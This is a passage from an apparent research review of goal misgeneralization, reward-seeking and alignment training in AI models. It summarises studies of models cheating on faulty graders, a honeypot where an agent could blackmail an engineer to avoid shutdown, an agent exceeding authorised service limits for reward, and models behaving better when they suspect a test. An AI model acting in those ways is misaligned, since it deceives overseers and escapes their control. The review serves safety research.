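Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these need not involve any idea of reward. *Physics of RL* notes that, in the extreme case, a system could memorize a good action for every training situation. Some alignment researchers also argue that reward is an unnatural thing to want, because it does not apply outside training and because people care much more about pleasure and pain than about how their brains' reward centres are wired.

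Others reply that the prediction does not depend on what a system thinks about. They argue that if training has selected a system for earning reward across a very broad range of tasks, one of the safest predictions about a new task is that the system will do what earns reward. That seems right for new tasks with a similar grader. The prediction is much weaker for situations without one, where a system that wants reward and a system with good habits may behave differently.

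The starting model may decide between goals that earn the same reward. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates this with a system that chooses among strategies. Strategy $i$ has probability $\pi_i$ and reward $r_i$, the average reward is $\bar r$, and the strategy's score $\theta_i$, which determines its probability, changes at the rate

$$\dot\theta_i=\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

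Two equally rewarded strategies have the same advantage, $r_i-\bar r$, so the one that starts out more common gets the larger update. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that the ratio of its probability to the other's keeps growing as long as some third strategy earns less reward.

In Geodesic's main simulation, one motivation works well everywhere, while another works equally well in training but badly elsewhere. Runs that started with different mixtures of the two had identical success rates throughout training, but only the run that started with more of the good motivation generalized well. When updates come from a limited number of sampled attempts, chance also matters, because whichever strategy the system happens to try in the first few steps gains a lead.

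A good starting point gives less protection when the grader makes mistakes. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work earns an average reward of 0.8, because the system can solve only 80% of the tasks, while cheating always earns 1. Suppose 9% of early attempts are honest, 1% are cheating and the rest earn nothing, so the average reward is 0.082. The score for honest work rises at a rate of $0.09\times(0.8-0.082)\approx0.065$, and the score for cheating at only $0.01\times(1-0.082)\approx0.009$, so honest work takes over first. But once the average reward approaches 0.8, honest work earns almost no more than the average, while cheating still earns 0.2 more. With enough further training, cheating takes over. In this model, a good starting point can permanently decide which behavior prevails when both earn the same reward, but it can only delay cheating when cheating earns more.

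Better graders reduce the incentive to cheat. If a more capable system and a more accurate grader raised the reward for honest work to 0.99, the advantage of cheating late in training would fall from 0.2 to 0.01. Starting from the same small share, cheating would at first spread about twenty times more slowly, and it might never become common in a training run of realistic length. A grader that reliably caught cheating would remove the incentive. But Højmark and colleagues point out that even with a perfect grader, a reward-seeker could misgeneralize in situations where nobody grades it.

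A separate argument for expecting schemers rather than reward-seekers is that far more schemers are possible, since almost any long-term goal gives a system a reason to earn reward in training. Critics reply that the number of possible goals means little without knowing how likely training is to produce each one. A million goals with a one-in-a-billion chance each have a combined chance of only 0.1%. Redwood Research gives a reason to expect reward-seekers instead, which is that a schemer has to retain the reasoning that would make it stop seeking reward when something else served its goal better. If training never uses that reasoning, it may disappear and leave a reward-seeker.

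### Are reward-seekers easier to manage?

Reward-seekers have some features that help developers. A pure reward-seeker wants reward in the current episode and does not care whether anyone deploys it afterwards. In an *honest test*, developers truthfully offer an agent control over its reward inside an isolated system. A reward-seeker should accept, even though accepting reveals its goal. A reward-seeker that monitors a copy of itself also has little reason to hide the copy's misbehaviour, since reporting it may earn reward. Redwood Research expects this to hold until the misbehaviour becomes too subtle for developers to confirm, or until the copy learns to manipulate the monitor.

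Tests that make the agent an honest offer work only if the agent believes it. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that responded to almost any interaction with long reasoning about what the testers really wanted. This reasoning was so layered that it could support nearly any interpretation of the model's motives.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* concludes that fitness-seekers are more likely than schemers and easier to defend against, but that wildly superhuman ones would still pose an enormous risk of loss of control. How easy the less capable ones are to defend against also depends on how developers respond to signs of reward-seeking. Training against every sign may select for agents that give up reward in order to be deployed, or for schemers, and neither would show those signs. An agent trained on honest tests might also keep its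 goal and learn not to believe what the tests offer.

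## What happens when language models are trained on narrow or broad sets of situations?

Safety training usually improves a language model most in situations that resemble the training, and the improvement often shrinks or disappears elsewhere. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape the character of Claude, a family of models made by the AI developer Anthropic, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is one developer's account of its experience rather than an experimental result. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, quoted by Reece (2026) in *Alignment and distrust*, calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment.

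Training on a wider range of situations helps in some experiments and not in others. None of the studies closest to this question applies an invariance penalty, so they test only the simpler remedy of adding varied situations to ordinary training.

### When the correct answer is always option A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) reproduced the CoinRun failure in language models. They turned 1,266 maths problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at option A. The reward was correct for every question, but a model could earn it as reliably by choosing A as by solving the problem.

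They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, got about 26% right and chose A 99% of the time. When trained on shuffled questions, the same model got about 67% right and chose A 33% of the time. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, although the reward was the same for solving them as for always choosing A. Larger size did not reliably prevent the failure, since Llama 3.1-8B fell to 31% accuracy.

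Learning the shortcut did not necessarily remove the models' ability to do the maths. On about 29% of the test questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached the right number in its written reasoning and then selected a wrong option, usually A. The preference for A also spread beyond maths. On 50 questions in subjects such as biology and logic, the same model chose A 72–80% of the time, compared with 24–32% after training on shuffled questions. On one ethical question, it picked the harmful option in 84% of samples when that option was A, and never when it was B.

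This fits the theory of environments that are too similar, because the answer's position never varied.

Adding variety later worked less well than having it from the start. After Mishra and colleagues trained the models for another 200 steps on shuffled questions, some returned almost to normal on maths, while others still favoured A. The preference for A persisted more outside maths, where two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time. That test was small, but the result resembles the persistence that Brown and Young found in maze agents.

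### Safe in chat, unsafe with tools

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found a similar gap in a much more realistic setting. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, including attempting sabotage.

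They then gave the model safety training on chat-like prompts. It behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in *agentic tasks*, where a model acts through tools, for example by editing files. Three remedies worked, which were making the safety training more diverse, preventing the cheating, and telling the model during training that the cheating is allowed (inoculation prompting).

A model that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only in chat will behave the same on chat-like prompts. The failure, in which behaviour depended on context, therefore fits the theory of what happens when training environments are too similar. More diverse training succeeded, which suggests that the lack of variety was a large part of the problem.

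In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) reached the same diagnosis for the Claude 4 models, whose safety training was almost entirely chat without tools. To test it, they trained the base model of Claude Sonnet 4 on several mixes of reinforcement learning tasks and compared the results. In the simple tasks, a user made a harmful request in chat, with few or no background instructions from a developer. In the augmented tasks, the user's request stayed the same, but the researchers added longer, more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that were never useful.

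Mixing in the augmented tasks made the model improve slightly but noticeably faster on tests of agentic misbehaviour. This is the study's cleanest evidence for variety, because the requests themselves did not change. It does not show that every kind of variety would help. The tests, like the augmented tasks, involved tools and complicated instructions, so the researchers had varied a feature that mattered for the tests, as researchers did by moving the coin in CoinRun.

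### Misbehaviour that only some prompts reveal

Varied training data can also hide misbehaviour. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. One proposed remedy is to mix the bad examples with harmless ones. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that this often leaves the misbehaviour in place but limits it to prompts that resemble the bad examples.

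In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of them were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers to "How do I make a quick buck?", but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about the maritime industry. The figure was 8.7% for a question about being bored on a fishing trip and zero for one about being bored on a road trip.

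The effect was larger when they mixed insecure code with harmless chat. They asked questions unrelated to programming, either plainly or with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the code examples. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Insecure code in the training mix | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, Python format |
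|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Raising the share of harmless chat from 10% to 80% barely changed GPT-4o's behaviour when the cue was present. Training first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless chat examples did not remove the problem either.

These results fit the theory of context-dependent behaviour. A model that treats code-like prompts and chat as separate cases can do well on all its training examples, so ordinary training does little to make it behave the same way in both. More harmless chat does not change that. Harmless examples that contain the cue would presumably help more, but a developer would first have to know what the cue was. The setting differs from goal misgeneralization in one respect, since the model was trained to write bad code, although it was not trained to misbehave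 more widely.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) show how a reward can produce such a split. They trained 11 language models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on conversations with simulated users. Half the users rewarded answers that pleased them in the short term, even if harmful, and the other half gave sensible feedback. In one example, one language model told an aspiring fashion model to "Go for it!" when she asked about smoking to stay thin, but gave a cautious new parent healthy ways to manage stress.

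The researchers measured how much more harmful the models' answers were to users who could be won over in this way than to other users. In a therapy setting, this gap shrank as model size increased (a rank correlation of −0.84). In settings about risky decisions and politics, it grew (+0.81 and +0.72). The therapy prompts stated the user's weaknesses openly, while in the other settings the model had to infer them from how the user wrote. By changing one feature at a time, the researchers traced the reversal to such cues and to the role the model was given.

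Sensible feedback from half the users therefore did not guarantee that the model would behave well towards the rest. But each run used a single setting and only 600 training examples, so the study does not show whether a wider range of settings would have removed the difference.

### Training on cases like the test

Kutasov and colleagues provide the most informative comparisons. They used three *honeypots*, staged situations where an AI agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials on average.

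The researchers first generated thousands of similar situations and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option, but this helped surprisingly little. They then used the same type of situation but had the assistant also reason about its ethics and values. They generated these responses with added instructions, which they deleted before training.

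They also built a set of chats in which the *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In the last step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar situations, good behaviour | 15% |
| Similar situations, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
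| The same, with about three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | 19% |
| Advice to users, with the final rewriting | about 1% |

Training on situations similar to the honeypots improved honeypot scores when the reasoning was good, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a broader set of failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such situations, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Among the experimental models, the one trained on the advice chats had the best overall audit result. Its training set had 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 85 million in the larger set of honeypots.

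### Variety or reasons?

Most of the improvement on the honeypots came from the content of the responses. With similar situations and the same good choices, better reasoning lowered misbehaviour from 15% to about 3%, and the result was much the same when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts. The advice chats show this even more clearly, because the dilemmas lowered the rate only to 19% until Claude rewrote the answers. But rewriting may have improved the judgements as well as the explanations, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of stating reasons.

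Ethical reasoning in the training data does not seem to be enough to produce the wider improvement in the audits, because the large honeypot set also contained it and did worse on them. The advice chats drew on different sections of the constitution and included problems as remote from blackmail as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. Their greater range may explain the better result, but they also differed from the honeypot set in who faced the dilemma. Nobody varied the range of situations while holding the quality of the reasoning fixed, so we don't know how much each contributed. Kutasov and colleagues think that both matter and found that the gains from their different methods add up.

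The poor audit results of the honeypot training fit the theory that training fails when its environments are too similar. The success of the advice chats fits neither that theory nor the theory of context-dependent behaviour. The chats contained no agentic tasks, like the chat-based safety training that had failed to carry over to agentic tasks for MacDiarmid and colleagues. One plausible explanation is that an answer with reasons gives more information about the intended goal than a good choice alone, since two different goals can lead to the same choice but would usually be supported by different reasons.

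More varied training data also did not reliably help models that flag misbehaviour in conversations. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) found that it consistently improved detection of scheming but had little effect, or even a negative one, on some other unfamiliar cases.

### Do documents and stories carry over?

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one honeypot when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They therefore trained models on generated documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well.

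The best mixture cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. This is again a wider effect than either theory would predict from training so unlike the test. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a much less encouraging result. The researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems choosing well in fictional scenarios, and a second copy on as many documents about AI systems choosing badly. A third copy received neither set. The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects a model's alignment. All three copies then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

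On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the three models ranked in the expected order. On most chat tests, the models trained on good and bad examples did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the model that had seen neither. In one chat test, the model trained on bad examples behaved better than the one trained on good examples. On agentic tests, the three averages did not differ significantly. The documents thus had less effect on tests that were less similar to the training material, which is the narrow generalization that Lindsey describes.

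The two results may be compatible. OpenAI's documents showed AI systems making choices in fictional scenarios, while Anthropic's also described the character and principles that Claude should have. Anthropic's later training included harmlessness tasks, which may have reinforced what the documents taught. OpenAI deliberately left such training out. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), the evidence on whether these effects survive later training is mixed.

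Training on documents can also change a model's statements more than its behavior. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a model trained on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating for reward as compatible with being aligned. The documents were meant to keep the model from getting worse in other ways when it learned to cheat. It still became more broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on 103 coding problems with faulty tests.

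### Anti-scheming training and awareness of tests

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) taught OpenAI's reasoning models to consider written principles against scheming before acting. They tested for *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. Across 26 kinds of evaluation unlike the training, covering more than 180 environments, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The training also largely stopped models from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had planted, although the researchers still found misbehaviour when they probed further.

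A thirtyfold reduction across so many unfamiliar tests looks like strong evidence that alignment training can carry over, but the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Schoen and colleagues found causal evidence that covert actions became rarer with this awareness and more common without it, and they could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

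More held-out tests would not settle the matter if the models recognized those as tests too, because all the evaluations would then share the feature of looking like a test. To the extent that awareness of being tested explains the result, the models' behaviour depends on context. The study also cannot separate the effect of varied situations from that of stated reasons, because the training taught principles and reasoning as well as good behaviour.

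### When a quarter of the tasks reward rule-breaking

Broad training offers little protection if the reward favours the wrong behaviour in some of the training situations. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on simulated workflows with explicit rules. In one workflow, the agent could complete jobs by calling an outside service, but was authorized to do so only up to a limit. The reward measured the work done, so exceeding the limit could earn more reward than any permitted strategy.

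In one run, only a quarter of the training tasks contained such a conflict between reward and rules. After 128 updates, the model gained reward by breaking the rules in 97.9% of attempts on the service task. The ordinary tasks presumably did not discourage this, since doing as much work as possible was also the best strategy there. The effect is closely related to that of the mistaken tests in the previous section. Because the problem is the reward, it fits neither the theory that the environments are too similar nor the theory that behaviour depends on context.

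Shen then subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the agent broke a rule. The penalty depends only on what the agent did, so it is not an invariance penalty. With this better reward, fairly narrow training carried over to a different kind of rule. A model trained on tasks about resource limits was tested on 32 unfamiliar tasks, where the evidence needed for approval changed during the work. It completed 89.1% of them without a violation, compared with 53.1% for a model trained on the task reward alone. Both models did all the work required.

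### Narrow training with broad effects

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, found an even wider effect from narrow data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences, which raised its average score on four measures of misalignment from 0.03 to 0.49. They then fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples of one of four harmless tasks: giving correct financial advice, giving correct medical advice, answering general knowledge questions, or recognizing its own summaries of news articles. Each task lowered the score to between 0.05 and 0.08.

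None of these tasks was varied or closely related to aesthetic preferences, so theories about the range of training environments do not explain the recovery. Tagade and colleagues suggest that the harmful training had unsettled the model's usual character instead of giving it a coherent bad one, in which case many kinds of ordinary training could restore it. Despite the low averages, the models might still misbehave when given a particular cue. For example, a GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code described itself almost normally until the researchers asked it to respond in a Python string.

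The order of training mattered too. For another model, Qwen2.5-32B, training on correct financial or medical advice was among the best remedies when it followed training on risky financial advice. When the same correct advice came first, the model ended up more misaligned than if it had received no preparation. A developer therefore has to judge a set of training situations by when the model is trained on it as well as by its contents.

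Narrowly targeted safety training can also carry over to new settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also reduced the problems on a held-out benchmark, in audits with longer conversations and in larger models. The agents had to improve scores on several benchmarks for each problem at once, which may have steered them away from fixes that worked on only one.

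## What other information can settle what varied environments leave open?

When several goals fit all the training data, choosing between them requires information beyond that data. Researchers have tried to supply this information through people's choices, an expert's help, written descriptions and changes to the training examples. Most of these methods still rely on situations where the goals lead to different behaviour, but they don't need a correct reward in those situations.

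### Choosing between two candidate goals

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) built an agent that considers two possible goals. They first trained it with the coin always on the right and recorded which situations earned reward. The agent then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, where it received no reward, and stored images from its first 50 steps. From these images and the earlier rewards, an algorithm called ACE produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could pick the correct function by comparing an image that scored highly on each. After this single choice, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, with the chosen function as its reward.

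| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always runs and jumps to the right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Maximizes the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| Maximizes the candidate a person chose | 71.7% |

The first row is needed as a baseline because an agent that only moves right often hits the coin on its way. Ordinary training added less than 4 points to that baseline. The version with the human choice added 16, but still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Some of those misses may be ordinary failures, such as hitting a monster. We can't tell how many, because the paper has no comparison with an agent trained on randomly placed coins.

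Averaging the two candidates helps in CoinRun because an agent can often reach both the coin and the wall. It would help much less if pursuing one goal meant giving up the other.

ACE is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how it generates its candidates. Armstrong and colleagues also describe DivDis, a published method of the same family, which trains one network with several outputs. Every output must fit the labelled data, and training penalizes the outputs for giving related answers on unlabelled data.

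The 50 extra levels were distinguishing environments, so this approach replaces the reward in such environments but still needs the environments. It also assumes that the intended goal is among the candidates. With eight candidates, three yes-or-no answers could be enough to pick one, but if all eight were proxies, no number of answers would identify the intended goal.

### Asking an expert for help

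An agent could also ask for help whenever it meets something unfamiliar. Trinh and colleagues tested this in CoinRun with an ordinary agent, which had learned to run to the right, and an expert they had trained on levels with randomly placed coins. The expert stood in for a human supervisor and chose the ordinary agent's next action whenever that agent asked for help.

In one version, the agent asked when it was unsure what to do, for example when its most likely action had a lower probability than in 80% of training steps. This always worked better than never asking. But the agent mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall and finding no coin, and rarely when it passed the coin. That makes sense, since an agent that has learned to run right has no reason to be unsure about running past a coin.

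The researchers then used an anomaly detector, which flags observations unlike those in training. They applied it to the images and, separately, to the agent's internal representation of them. The detector did better than the measures of uncertainty, but no better than asking for help at random moments. Random requests probably worked well because they came throughout the level, so the expert could steer the agent before it went wrong.

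Detecting the relevant kind of unfamiliarity is hard because every new level is unfamiliar in some way. The layout, background and monsters all change, while the coin takes up only a few pixels. Which differences matter depends on the intended goal, which the agent has failed to learn. Since the agent's internal state did not seem to represent the coin, a detector that relied on that state could hardly pick up that the coin had moved.

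To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues used the test levels to train two policies that decide when to ask for help. The policy given the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's internal representation asked more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%). It mostly asked near ledges, where many of the coins were. Both policies did far better than the other methods, but developers would need the test levels in advance to train them.

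Asking for help therefore replaces varied environments with a supervisor who knows the right action, but it works only if the agent asks in time. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for a harder version of the problem, in which the agent must learn when to hand over control without ever interacting with the expert during training.

### Stating the goal in words

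A reward is a single number, and many different tasks can produce the same number. *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces* (2023), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, therefore turns to language. The argument uses entropy, $H$, which measures how much information a message carries on average:

$$H(\text{reward})<H(\text{instruction})\le H(\text{intended task})$$

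An instruction may leave something out, but it should leave out less than a reward does if developers put the same effort into both. This is an unproven hypothesis.

An agent that is given instructions in language still has to learn what the words mean. If every training level comes with the instruction "go to the coin" and every coin is at the right-hand end, the instruction could also mean "go right". Language adds information only if the agent has learned the words in other settings, where coins were not always at the right-hand end. Variety is still necessary, but it can come from the text used to train a language model.

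Even a model that knows what the words in its instructions mean may follow the pattern in its examples instead. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher written instructions for evaluating arithmetic expressions, along with examples in which some values were always missing and the model had to ask for them. When no values were missing, Gopher still asked a redundant question before answering.

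A language model can also supervise another agent. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) trained a maze agent for 50 million steps with the cheese in a limited region near the top right corner. They showed GPT-4 some of the agent's runs and asked how its goal might fail to generalize. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified that the training did not distinguish the cheese from its location.

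The agent then ran, without training, in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of these runs, and the researchers trained a reward model on its preferences. For the last 25 million steps, the agent trained in the original mazes again, with this reward model as its only source of reward.

The method improved performance in the test for seven sizes of the cheese's region, most at size 4. It did not help at size 1, where the cheese never moved. The final stage took place in those same mazes, so even a perfect reward model would have rewarded going to the corner and going to the cheese equally. A newer model than GPT-4 would presumably judge the runs better, but that would not remove this limit.

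GPT-4 was useful even though it was poor at the task. It could solve only 10% of mazes, but it correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese in 77% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Training Claude on reasons and principles, as described in the previous section, also conveys a goal in words.

### Telling a reward model what matters

The methods closest to invariance learning apply to reward models, which developers train on pairs of answers that people have ranked. If people tend to prefer the longer answer, a reward model may learn to reward length. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trains reward models to be invariant to attributes such as length and sycophancy. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that such methods require developers to name the irrelevant attributes, which are hard to anticipate.

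*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by listing what *should* matter. In its method, Crome, a language model names attributes such as factual accuracy and relevance, then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. For example, a long and a short answer about photosynthesis are equally useless to someone asking about taxes, so a reward model that scores the long one higher must be responding to something irrelevant.

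If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$, the training loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

This is smallest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. It works much like an invariance penalty. Its advantage over the penalty in invariant risk minimization (IRM) is that fitting all the human rankings perfectly does not make it vanish, because it compares scores on separate pairs.

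With one 9-billion-parameter model, Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 81.2% to 87.8%. On the test's safety questions, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 87.1%. On difficult chat questions, however, Crome did worse than a rival method in three of six comparisons. The researchers also altered answers without changing their meaning, for instance by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. Crome was the more accurate method for 21 of 23 such alterations, although its training had not included them.

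A theorem about an idealized version helps explain why nobody has to list the irrelevant attributes. The number of rewritten examples needed to control the sampling error grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant attributes, whereas IRM needs more environments than there are varying features. Deliberately changing one attribute while holding everything else fixed is more informative than observing another environment. But the theorem assumes that rewrites are perfect and that changing a relevant attribute never changes an irrelevant one. Real rewrites violate the second assumption, since a clearer answer may also be longer. The ties are partly meant to compensate for this.

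Yang and colleagues do not name attributes of either kind. Their method, CausalRM, splits the reward model's internal representation into two parts and computes the reward from the first part alone. It limits how much information the first part can carry and trains the second part to contain nothing that predicts people's preferences.

They tested it by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. Compared with training on unaltered data, an ordinary reward model lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy and CausalRM lost 1.7. The test was demanding because choosing by the phrase alone, and guessing when it did not help, would pick the preferred answer in 80% of training pairs, while the ordinary model trained on unaltered data did so in only 70.6% of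 held-out pairs.

It isn't obvious why CausalRM did so well. The phrase predicts preferences in training, so removing predictive information from the second part should move information about the phrase into the first, where it can affect the reward. Limiting the first part's information presumably helps, although an earlier method that used only this kind of limit lost 4.0 points. Nothing in the training data shows that the phrase is irrelevant, so CausalRM's success probably depends on its inductive bias and may not extend to other proxies.

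Better reward models seem to produce better language models. On familiar maths problems, a language model trained with CausalRM reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 67.8% for one trained with an ordinary reward model. But a language model can misgeneralize even when the reward it was trained on is correct.

### Explaining unwanted behaviour away

Inoculation prompting uses training examples with an added instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught it both habits. When each example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. An instruction about capitals suppressed the capitals instead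 of the Spanish.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. In support of this, they found that instructions worked only if they described the unwanted behaviour. In another experiment, they taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then also worked as an inoculation, though the effect was weaker in a similar experiment with a character who wrote in capitals.

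The training data fit two rules, "always answer in Spanish" and "answer in Spanish when told to". Every example includes the instruction to answer in Spanish, so the data contain no evidence about what to do without it. Inoculation makes the second rule easier to learn and relies on the model's inductive bias to favor it.

This may explain why the unwanted behaviour can come back. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt could trigger misalignment, even when they meant the opposite. Training on the model's own answers, or including written reasoning, made this less common but did not eliminate it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the same weakness when inoculation came earlier in training. A cue containing the invented word from the inoculation prompts raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51 on familiar kinds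 of test, and negating the prompt often did not prevent this.

A small amount of variety helps considerably. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly et al., 2026) used training sets in which 5% of examples showed the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. It paired these clean examples with varied ordinary prompts, repeated them until they made up a quarter of training, and inoculated the rest. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, this reduced the unwanted behaviour under ordinary prompts and kept more of the wanted behaviour than standard inoculation did. Repeating the same clean examples with the inoculation prompt attached helped less, so the change of prompt mattered.

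The clean examples work like levels with the coin out of place, and again a small share was enough. Mistakenly including examples of the unwanted behaviour among them undid much of the benefit, while inoculating clean examples unnecessarily did little harm.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tried to stop users from bringing the behaviour back. They replaced the English instruction with a new token that they trained for the purpose and removed before deployment. This worked for reward hacking but failed for sycophancy and harassment. Their analysis indicates that the model keeps the behaviour, but that users cannot supply the inputs that trigger it. The method is therefore safe only if no ordinary input has the same effect as the removed token.

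### Does someone have to foresee the ambiguity?

The common objection to all these methods is that someone must first suspect the right ambiguity. To inoculate a model against Spanish, for example, a developer has to know that the Spanish is unwanted. Even that knowledge may not be enough. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its inoculation prompts often failed to bring out the unwanted behaviour, and cites evidence that inoculation works better when the prompt does bring it out.

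One reply is that a general suspicion can be enough. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three different datasets, one of which contained only unpopular tastes in art and music. They could also protect a model against a hidden trigger without knowing what the trigger was, by mentioning "an unusual token" in the prompt. But prompts that did not mention a trigger were much less effective, so the developer still had to suspect the right kind of problem.

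Srivastava and colleagues respond by describing the intended goal instead of its proxies, because the attributes that make an answer good are far fewer than those that merely accompany good answers. This seems right for factual accuracy and relevance. It is less reassuring for goals that people find hard to express as a list of attributes, because the reward model learns any mistake in the list.

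Developers could also ask an AI system to predict the problems. GPT-4 identified the problem with the cheese, but one sample answer listed eight possible problems, including moving walls, irregular mazes and fake cheeses. Nait El Barj and Sautory acted only on the cheese's location, which earlier research had shown to matter. With a new system, developers would have to test all eight, which is still much easier than starting with no list. The adversarial search in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* doesn't require a list, at least for levels that developers can build.

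The most convincing reply comes from Armstrong and colleagues' experiment, where the algorithm proposed the two goals and the person only had to recognize the right one. Recognizing a goal is usually easier than anticipating how it might go wrong, but it requires an example in which the difference is visible. A picture can show that an agent has reached a wall instead of a coin, but passing tests would not show whether a coding agent is trying to write correct code or only to pass the tests, unless someone had already found a test that was wrong.
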